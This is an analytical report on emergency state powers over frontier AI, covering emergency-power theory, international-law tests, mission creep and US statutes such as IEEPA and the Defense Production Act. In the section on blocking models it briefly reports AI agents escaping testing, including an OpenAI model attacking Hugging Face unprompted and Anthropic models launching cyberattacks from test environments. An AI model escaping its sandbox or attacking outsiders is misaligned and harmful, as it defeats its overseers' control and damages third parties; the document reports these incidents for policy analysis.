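# How emergency state powers over frontier AI expand, and how they can be limited and contested

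## What an emergency power is and what makes its use legitimate

An emergency power is a legal power that lets the executive act faster or go further than ordinary law allows, on the grounds that a threat is urgent. Governments have used such powers in wars, uprisings, epidemics and economic crises to detain people, close borders, take over factories or forbid trade. In 2026 the United States used powers of this kind on Anthropic, a company that builds frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models of their time. The debate over such powers long predates AI, and concerns who may declare that ordinary rules no longer suffice, what that person may then do, and who can stop them.

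Ordinary law is designed to slow a government down. For example, an agency often has to publish a draft rule and hear objections to it, and a prosecutor has to persuade a judge. An emergency power lets officials skip or postpone such steps. Because these steps usually protect someone, any theory of emergency power needs an account of what replaces them.

### Three forms of the power

In the familiar form of emergency power, the head of government formally declares an emergency, which activates dormant clauses in other statutes. Emergency measures can accumulate. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) recounts that in 1974 two US senators, Frank Church and Charles Mathias, found nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force and a state of emergency that had run almost without a break since 1933. A declaration at least has a date and a text, so opponents know what to vote against.

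A standing statute lets an agency issue an urgent order without an emergency declaration, once the agency has made a finding about, say, a product or a supplier. Export-control and procurement laws contain such powers. The finding is the trigger, meaning the condition that must be met before officials may use an emergency power. Often the same agency makes the finding and issues the order, and the public may learn of the order only if the recipient discloses it.

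Officials can pressure a company informally, without any legal act. An official asks the company to delay a product or change a contract, and the request has force because both sides know which order could follow a refusal if the government invoked a declaration or statute. A company that gives way has little to show a judge, and it may have good commercial reasons not to complain.

Most of the theory of emergency powers is about declarations. This leaves a gap, because a check that applies only to declarations does not limit what an agency does by letter or an official does by phone.

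### Theories of control

The oldest model separates the person who decides that there is an emergency from the person who gets the power. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman, describes how this worked in the Roman Republic. The Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had a strong reason to resist unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for at most six months, and his term could not be renewed. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom stayed past the end of his term.

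The legal historian Lukas van den Berge argues in *Roman Dictatorship* that informal restraints, rather than formal legal ones, held the dictator back. If he is right, a modern state that copies the six-month time limit copies the less important part of the arrangement. The cases of Sulla and Caesar, who later took the title without the six-month term, support his view. Ackerman objects to the Roman model on more practical grounds. Modern states choose experienced politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to replace them with a stranger just as an emergency begins.

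Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, denied that law could limit emergency power. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922. On his view, legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and no statute can list every danger or response in advance. Somebody must therefore decide that normal conditions have lapsed, and nobody can derive that decision from the rules. Whoever makes it is sovereign, and legal limits last only as long as the sovereign tolerates them. Article 16 of the French constitution comes close to this, because the president judges whether a threat qualifies, which measures it requires and how long they last. Charles de Gaulle used it once, against a military revolt in Algeria in 1961, and critics attacked him for keeping it in force for months after the revolt had failed.

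Schmitt is right that nobody can list every danger, but his conclusion also assumes that a single person must decide everything, and constitutions show that this is false. In Rome, one body proposed an emergency appointment, a second made it and a third held the power. Germany's present constitution allows only narrow restrictions on basic rights in an emergency and protects the working of the Constitutional Court throughout. Its drafters knew that broad emergency clauses had helped the Nazis rise. *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, a New Rambler Review review of Benjamin Straumann's work on Roman constitutional thought, adds that Roman practice in a crisis preserved *provocatio*, the citizen's right of appeal against an official's decision. It also draws on Cicero to argue that "the people" is itself a legal idea, so nobody can save the people by abandoning the law, though this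 argument will not persuade anyone whose worry is a large number of deaths.

Ackerman bases his own proposal on a different diagnosis. He argues that a terrorist attack shatters public confidence but does not threaten the existence of an established democracy, and that frightened politicians then pass repressive laws that outlast the fear. He therefore proposes a special emergency regime, written in calm times, that allows visible and forceful action for a short period and then requires a return to normal. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. After that it would need legislative approval, with a larger majority for each renewal. The state would compensate innocent people it had detained. Judges would enforce the timetable and oversee the treatment of detainees, but they would not be asked to manage the public's panic.

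Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that it is hard to tell what Ackerman's regime would permit. Sometimes he seems to mean only detention, and sometimes an open-ended list of measures. They also point out that the scheme adds nothing unless it allows what the constitution otherwise forbids, and they fear that treating an emergency as a separate period encourages a country to forget what it did during that time. The vagueness seems to me the most serious of these problems, or at least the one that matters most for technology, because a timetable limits how long officials may act, but an order to destroy a system or hand it over can take full effect in the first week.

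Gross would leave the law unchanged in an emergency. An official who believes that the nation's safety requires breaking it does so, says so openly, and waits for the public's verdict. The public may demand prosecution or resignation, or it may approve through an immunity statute or re-election. Because the official cannot know the verdict when she acts, she has a reason to hold back. In Gross's test case, the police torture a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall, to find out where it is. Torture stays illegal, and the officers risk their careers and liberty. Gross rejects both of the usual answers. He calls it naive or hypocritical to hold that the same rules apply in war and peace, because governments that face a calamity do what they think necessary anyway. He also opposes stretching the law to fit the crisis, because the stretched law stays in place afterward.

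Ackerman replies that lawlessness may escalate once officials embrace it in public, since the same officials can stir up the fear that wins them approval. Gross's model depends on officials admitting that they broke the law, yet he expects that the police in his own example would, in practice, deny the torture or call it lawful. Officials with broad standing statutes have even less need to confess, because they can nearly always cite a clause as authority. Gross also limited his argument to violent crises, excluding economic crises and natural disasters, so applying it to a dispute over a software company would stretch it.

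In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency, giving great weight to its judgment. Every government trades some liberty for some security, they argue, and an emergency changes the right balance between them. The executive can act quickly, keep secrets and draw on intelligence that judges and legislators lack. Posner and Vermeule think history suggests that courts and legislatures mostly do defer. They doubt that panic makes executive decisions systematically worse, or that emergency measures ratchet ever upward. Gross, though no ally of theirs, accepts much of their description. He quotes Francis Biddle, attorney general during the Second World War, who wrote that "the Constitution has not greatly bothered any wartime President."

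The weak point in Posner and Vermeule's case for deference is the executive's advantage in information, because the executive partly creates it. Ackerman expects early mistakes after any surprise attack, and expects governments to hide them. If a court then defers because it lacks the facts, it rewards the government for withholding them. Voters are no better informed. Courts have also not always deferred. Tribe and Gudridge find "considerable judicial ingenuity" in the US Supreme Court's domestic security cases of the Cold War, though they disagree with some of the results. Posner and Vermeule's case is strongest in the first hours, when delay may lead to deaths, and weaker by the tenth month, when the government has had time to show a judge the evidence.

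### The tests in international law

The closest thing to an agreed standard is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. It allows a state to derogate from the treaty, which means to suspend some of its duties under it, during an officially proclaimed public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture.

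Two documents explain what this requires. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, gave its interpretation in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). The other document is the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which came out of a meeting of 31 experts in Sicily in 1984. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists (AAICJ), a non-governmental group, initiated the meeting, according to the AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles*. The principles are an expert interpretation, and no state has signed them as a treaty.

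Many emergency orders never involve derogation under Article 4. In a United Nations record of the committee's drafting debate, one member, Mr Rivas Posada, observes that many states proclaim an emergency without taking measures that could breach the Covenant. Even in the pandemic, states had notified only 36 derogations by 5 May 2020, although the *Interim report* (2020) of the International Law Association's Committee on Human Rights in Times of Emergency treats that number as part of an unprecedented wave. Without derogating, a state can still restrict certain rights under limitation clauses that apply in normal times. The Siracusa Principles set heavily overlapping tests for derogations and limitations.

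The first condition is legality, which requires a national law of general application that is clear, accessible to everyone and already in force when the state acts. The state may apply a limitation only for the purpose the law prescribes. National security here covers only the protection of the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force, and a state may not use it as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limits.

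The government must prove that an emergency measure is necessary, and the measure fails this test if ordinary restrictions would have dealt with the threat. Even under a valid declaration of emergency, the Human Rights Committee requires a separate justification for each measure, including after a major industrial accident. For derogations, the Siracusa Principles also require an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and rule out measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger." This condition is hard to apply to AI, because a government that restricts a model over what someone might do with it is acting on a forecast. Much depends on how reliable the forecast is and how soon the harm would come.

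Proportionality requires that a measure be suited to its aim, no more restrictive than needed, and not out of scale with the harm it averts. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with one kind of cyberattack. Shutting the model down for every user would be suited to stopping that help, but it would be more restrictive than needed if blocking that one capability worked as well.

Limited duration means that a derogation must end as soon as the emergency allows. The state must then restore rights in full, and under the Siracusa Principles it must also compensate people who suffered injustice.

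Article 4's non-discrimination clause forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The list omits nationality and political opinion, so the clause itself does not plainly forbid an emergency measure that burdens only foreigners or only a government's critics. For ordinary limitations, the Siracusa Principles refer to the Covenant's general equality clause, whose longer list includes political opinion and national origin.

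Finally, review has to come from outside the executive. The United Nations text calls for prompt and periodic independent review by the legislature and for effective remedies for the people affected. It also says the judgment of the national authorities "cannot be accepted as conclusive," which is hard to reconcile with strong deference to them.

These tests have limited force in American courts. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a declaration that its main provisions are not self-executing, so litigants cannot rely on them directly, and the Covenant protects individuals rather than companies. The tests are therefore more useful for judging an order than for getting it overturned.

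### Legitimacy and accountability

A power is legitimate if the law grants it, the state can justify it to those it binds, and officials use it for the reason they gave. Officials are accountable if they must give their reasons to someone who can correct or penalise them. Legitimacy and accountability often occur together, but one can exist without the other.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the government defended a wartime order that excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry from a designated military area. The Supreme Court, which could have struck the order down, heard the government's reasons and upheld it, setting a precedent that Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent "lies about like a loaded weapon." President Ford symbolically rescinded the underlying presidential order in 1976, and Congress granted compensation to former inmates of the camps in 1988. Ackerman writes that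 by the 1980s it was hard to find a constitutional commentator with a good word for the decision. Accountability had operated, at least in form, but had left an illegitimate measure standing.

Conversely, a secret order may be lawful, well founded and faithful to its purpose even if nobody outside the agency ever examines it. Outsiders then have only the agency's word that it is legitimate.

### Mission creep

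Mission creep is the growth of a power beyond the reason first given for it. It has four dimensions, and a power can grow along one without growing along the others.

An emergency power grows in purpose when officials use it against a new kind of problem. While France was still drafting Article 16, a clause for threats to the state's survival, a justice ministry working group suggested that it might be used against a general strike. A power grows in targets when officials use it against new people. President Roosevelt applied the label "enemy combatant" to an American who served in the German army, and President Bush later applied it to suspected members of al Qaeda. Ackerman notes that few people belong to the German military, but anyone can be suspected of complicity with a terrorist network.

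Emergency powers expand when the government adds new tools under the old justification. Gross lists several that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001, including special military tribunals and the monitoring of conversations between suspects and their lawyers. Powers also expand in duration, which is the easiest dimension to measure. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each term could last no more than a year, but a simple majority in parliament could renew it indefinitely.

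Gross argues that the public accepts emergency measures because people assume they can keep emergency and normal life apart. They expect the measures to end with the danger and to affect only those who cause it. These beliefs make it harder to notice when the measures last longer or are applied to more people.

An emergency power that outgrows its original purpose is not necessarily being abused. If a legislature openly debates the wider use and votes for it, the wider power can be legitimate. Nor has history moved only toward wider powers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, whom Gross cites as a dissenting voice, saw a "generally ameliorative trend" in the protection of civil liberties in wartime. Judging whether a particular power has crept beyond its original purpose requires a record of the reason officials first gave for it, and informal pressure seldom leaves one.

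## Whether frontier AI calls for extraordinary powers

Governments have a reason to want emergency powers over frontier AI if it could do serious harm quickly and controlling a few companies would prevent that harm. Both conditions are disputed. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal" technology, comparing it with electricity, the car and the internet. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that the economy so far supports their view, since growth was average and unemployment was under 5 per cent. He was much more worried about safety, because AI systems can develop dangerous abilities that even their developers do not expect.

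Thompson wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as an abnormal technology that "compels the government to ..." against selling dangerous products. He concluded that AI is abnormal but did not say which regulations he meant. Kapoor and Narayanan quote the passage in their reply, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and argue against powers of this kind. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also say that they do not sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Calling AI abnormal therefore does little to settle whether extraordinary powers are justified, and anyone who wants such powers has to argue for particular ones.

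### The case for a power to block models

Supporters of emergency powers over frontier AI argue that serious harm could arrive faster than a legislature can act, that only a few firms have the means to stop it, and that a model may have dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee. They cite incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of testing. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model did so and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instruction. Anton Leicht adds in *Locked Down*, an essay on the growing state control of AI, that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments.

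Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest version of the argument from speed in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Thompson explains that this might happen if a model that can write its own code builds a better model, which in turn builds a better one. He reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60 per cent.

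Clark's figure is a forecast by someone with a stake in the industry, but the argument from speed does not depend on it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that an attacker can use a new capability at once, without the slow changes in companies and workplaces that delay AI's effect on jobs. Still, speed does not show that the executive should act without a law, because it is at least as good a reason to pass one early. Amodei's own remedy is a statute, which would have to get through the same slow Congress.

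Only a few firms have the newest capabilities at any given time. Leicht observes that the worst risks have appeared at the most safety-conscious organisations because only they have models dangerous enough to pose them, and he expects this to change. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. If so, a government that blocks a release does little more than delay public access to similar capabilities.

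Unforeseen abilities are the hardest of the three to build a policy on. Amodei admits that Anthropic's voluntary safety rules have suffered from a fixed list of requirements, which can take up most of the effort while omitting some of the largest risks. A law that names the dangers in advance would have the same problem. Giving more weight to unforeseen abilities strengthens the case for granting officials broad discretion, which Amodei says he wants to avoid.

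Amodei's proposal resembles how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could "block or deter" deployment if the tests indicated that a model posed unacceptable risks. Amodei would confine this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He had previously favoured transparency rules because he thought the dangers were too unclear to regulate well. He says those rules are no longer enough, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious risks to cybersecurity.

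Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, not on its own view of the danger. It might have to sue to obtain a remedy. If catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a provisional measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

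These limits would address many of the objections to emergency powers, because they separate the body that finds the danger from the one that acts on it and involve a judge early. But Anthropic presents them as options that lawmakers can combine as they choose, so a legislature could adopt the power to block models and leave out the court.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The size thresholds weaken the first accusation because they exempt small competitors. But they would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, and Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary. The industry also disagrees about the central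 power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that under OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, the evaluator cannot block deployment.

Some critics thought Amodei had invited wider government control than he asked for. Two days after his essay, the government issued an export order that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged far-reaching controls, but he objected to the order as a step towards centralised control of computing. Their remarks suggest that warnings meant to support a narrow power can help officials justify a wider one, though they have no bearing on whether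 independent testing under a statute would work.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts activity to prevent a harm that officials anticipate but no one has yet shown to occur. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer barred from releasing a model because a criminal might misuse it. And it bypasses normal governance through unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention need not have all three marks. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, but they ask for a stronger justification the more marks a measure has, especially where a less restrictive measure would also work.

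Amodei's proposal is precautionary, and where the risk is misuse, it burdens the developer of the model. It lacks the third mark of an extraordinary power, because Congress would have to enact it. By this measure it is much less extraordinary than an order the executive issues on its own authority, even if both would keep the same model off the market.

The attack on Hugging Face makes the other two marks harder to apply. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before it happened, and mainly about misuse. When a company's own agents attack an outsider, the harm has already occurred and the company is close to its cause. Ordering that company to stop running the agents is then much like ordinary safety regulation. Ordering it to withhold a model because a terrorist might someday use it remains extraordinary on both counts. Officials could switch from the first reason to the second without changing the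 wording of the order, so it matters which reason they record.

### Whether controls would have to keep widening

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object that a policy of denying people access to dangerous capabilities cannot stay limited. They compare it with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Those efforts were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because the core techniques are well known and rivals, especially other states, can match the leading models within months.

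To deny others access to capable AI, a government would have to go beyond the leading companies and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then paid online access to capable models. That would require a licensing system with continuing authority over releases, and perhaps over published research. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of extraordinary powers to say where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for each new model or restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

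Anthropic's framework partly limits its scope by naming four risks and the developers it would cover, but it also says that the list of risks may need to change. Amodei expects that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

The escalation argument holds only if the government aims to deny access for the long term. If it wants only a few months for defenders to repair their software, it can let the restriction expire when rivals catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this use of delay. They place voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale and consider export controls on chips modest.

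The argument also assumes that a government will extend its controls when they begin to fail, rather than give them up. The paper's historical examples are mixed on this point. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also retreated from its restrictions on encryption software. Terrorism with dynamite, however, led to a larger surveillance apparatus at the FBI.

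Rivals might not catch up, leaving only two or three developers able to reach the most dangerous capabilities. That could happen if self-improving models gave whoever built them first the durable advantage that Thompson describes. A government could then test those developers' models and leave open-weight models and smaller firms alone. It would have no technical need to widen its controls, so this part of the escalation argument would fail.

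Leicht thinks controls would widen anyway, for political reasons. If officials let a company offer a model online, they will ask whether a rival could copy its abilities by collecting its answers. They will also ask whether someone with paid access could get around its safeguards, and whether someone could steal it from an ordinary data centre. Companies can usually answer only that such things are unlikely or would take time. Leicht doesn't expect this to satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician, so each question leads to a further control, even when only one company is involved.

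Leicht also doubts that the controls would erode. Governments can influence the chips, large data centres and vast investment that AI depends on, and the state could use advanced AI to watch for competitors. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls would keep growing because they fail, whereas Leicht thinks they would grow and last because they work. His forecast draws on a few months of events, and he acknowledges that officials often partly reverse their first moves. Still, it implies that having a small number of developers makes narrow powers possible without making them likely. A blocking power is most likely to stay narrow if it delays named developers for a stated period, and least likely if it aims to keep a spreading capability from everyone permanently.

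### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing repairs. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders came to use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, which require much more than information.

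They admit that the earlier transition was painful and that teenagers could at one point bring down major shopping sites. Resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they do not think the US federal government is good at these. The executive alone can issue an order to a company, and the order places the burden on those who create the risk. This helps explain why officials might use extraordinary powers even if resilience would work better.

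There is broad agreement on the need for resilience, but not on what to do while defences are incomplete. The second half of Anthropic's framework calls for DNA screening, faster software repair and support for local utilities and hospitals. It also points out that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. If rivals really are only months behind, a last-minute restriction cannot give society enough time to prepare for a biological attack, though it might allow time to fix the worst flaws in important software. Amodei adds that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Resilience is least developed for loss of control over AI systems, where Anthropic says much more work is needed.

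### Preparing powers in advance

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it well later. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that it will eventually need some governance and that competent institutions take a long time to build. Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly.

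Winter and Bullock say that their proposal would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. That is plausible for hiring experts and collecting information. But they also want regulators to have "appropriately flexible authorities", and the burden of those is harder to see. Regulators can leave a flexible power unused in calm years and then use it extensively during a scare, so the statute has to set limits on it from the start.

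*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, argues that serious international cooperation on AI may become possible only after a crisis. It recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response in advance, and defining beforehand the conditions that trigger domestic emergency decisions, subject to democratic accountability. Its case studies, which include the 2007–08 financial crisis and the pandemic, suggest that crisis measures work best when they build on existing institutions and expertise. A predefined trigger would not cover every unforeseen AI ability, but officials who went beyond it would have to explain why.

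### The government as a source of danger

Most of these proposals treat AI as the danger and the government as the protector. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the research organisation Forethought warns that governments will use frontier AI for war, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where outside checks are already weak. One remaining check is that officials and soldiers can refuse an order, as several South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. An AI system that replaced them might obey, and it might also remove the bureaucratic friction that slows a leader down. Making AI reliably follow instructions does not solve this problem, because the person giving the instructions may be the one attempting a coup.

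The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* starts from a similar worry and reaches a libertarian conclusion. It argues that the greatest danger may be a government made more powerful by AI, and that the federal government should generally not regulate AI at all. Amodei shares part of this worry, because he doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI, but he supports regulation.

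The warning applies more to some powers than to others. An order that only stops a release gives officials influence over a company, but it does not give them the model. An order that compels a company to work for the state, or transfers its systems to the state, can give the executive the capabilities that Forethought fears. Forethought therefore wants a template for government-led AI projects to be drafted before a crisis leads to such a project. The template would include shared control, outside audits and a sunset clause, which would end the project's powers on a set date unless they were renewed.

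### The administration's position

By autumn 2026 the US administration officially favoured voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four commitments: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called this "self-policing". The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to put the commitments into law.

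On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would write internal risk management and independent evaluation into law, and the AI Kill Switch Act concerns shutdowns.

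The accord's four commitments are voluntary and apply only to the companies; none limits what the government may do. A separate presidential order in June had set up voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Leicht expects officials with that early access to find that they can delay a model by prolonging its evaluation, without issuing an order that a company could challenge.

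## The legal powers governments can already use on AI developers

Congress has not passed an emergency statute for frontier AI. An official who wants to stop a model, compel a developer to supply one or take over its computers therefore has to use a law written for something else, such as tank factories, radio stations or missile parts. How much power each law gives the government depends on what triggers it, who decides to use it, what it allows against an AI developer, how long it lasts, and who can review its use.

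### Powers that depend on a declared emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how an American president declares a national emergency. It does not define an emergency, so the president decides whether there is one. He must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes whose powers he intends to use. The declaration itself imposes nothing on a company. It lapses after a year unless the president renews it, as presidents routinely do. Congress can end it earlier by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

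Presidents most often declare emergencies to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It then lets the president block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In 2023 President Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. A president could also use it to forbid an American developer from dealing with foreign customers, investors or suppliers, but it would hardly apply to a sale between two American companies.

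The president may not use IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, compact discs and artworks. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a model's answers, and perhaps also its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The Treasury, which runs most IEEPA programmes, reads the exemption more narrowly. Its sanctions rules deny the exemption to works that do not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and to software that export-control law covers. On that reading, an answer that a model has yet to write for a paying customer is not exempt. The exemption probably protects open-weight models best, since their weights are finished and public.

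Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a much blunter power. If he proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he can close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control. (For radio stations, a "public peril" or other national emergency is enough.) No court has decided whether a data centre counts as a wire communication facility. The Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to transmission, so the government could at least argue that the power covers the cables and network equipment that connect a data centre to its users. Shutting those down would take an online model out of service. The power over wire facilities lasts until six months after the war or threat of war ends, unless Congress sets an earlier date. The owner is owed compensation and can sue for more.

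### The Defense Production Act

The president, or an agency acting for him, can issue orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) without a declared emergency. They only have to consider an order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, a term Congress has extended well beyond war. In October 2026, the administration used the Act's funding powers to raise petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

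The mildest power a government has over an AI developer is to demand information. Biden used it in an executive order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. A stronger power is the priority order, which puts the government ahead of a company's other customers. The US government regularly uses such orders, including for software. Because a developer's computing capacity is limited, a very large order could leave civilian customers with little service even without a ban on the product.

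The strongest powers, under the Defense Production Act (DPA), let the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that how the DPA applies depends on which of two things the government demands.

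The government might demand the same model without the contractual restrictions. It could argue that it was asking for an existing product on different terms, which the allocation power's broad language about conditions seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is demanding a new product. The government might instead demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards, but a retrained model looks far more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

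Whether the DPA can compel a company to make something it does not already make is disputed. The former military appeals judge James Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites, reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency think it can. Baker himself thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. The major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that vague statutory wording gives the executive vast powers, supports his view. A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), partly supports it too. The regulation lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But both protections apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", as Rozenshtein puts it, so the executive can remove them.

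Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills procedural gaps, and one magistrate judge refused its request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government this power. The DPA expressly authorises compulsion, so the government would start with a stronger case today. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as an editorial choice, which the courts have not settled.

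The DPA is a poor tool for keeping a model from the public. Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The government also cannot use the Act to seize a model outright. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

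A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) faces a fine and up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein therefore expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. He also observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. The threat was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, because a DPA order implies that the country needs the product.

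Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it with short extensions, the second of which ran to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September contains the clause moving the date to December, and Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the bill the next day. The previous extension was part of the annual defence bill, whose prospects were uncertain by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

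If the Act lapses again, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts. They can arguably still place priority orders under some existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few provisions never expire. One protects a company from liability for anything it does to comply with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company therefore has one less reason to resist an order, because customers who lose service as a result cannot recover damages from it.

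A bill in the House would narrow the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president issue priority and allocation orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also extend the Act to 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0, but by August the Senate had no companion bill. The new condition would not be hard to meet, because the president declares national emergencies himself, but he would at least have to publish the declaration.

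### Export controls and private letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act has no expiry date, and the department can use it without a declared emergency. It usually does so by publishing a rule. In January 2025 it published one that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

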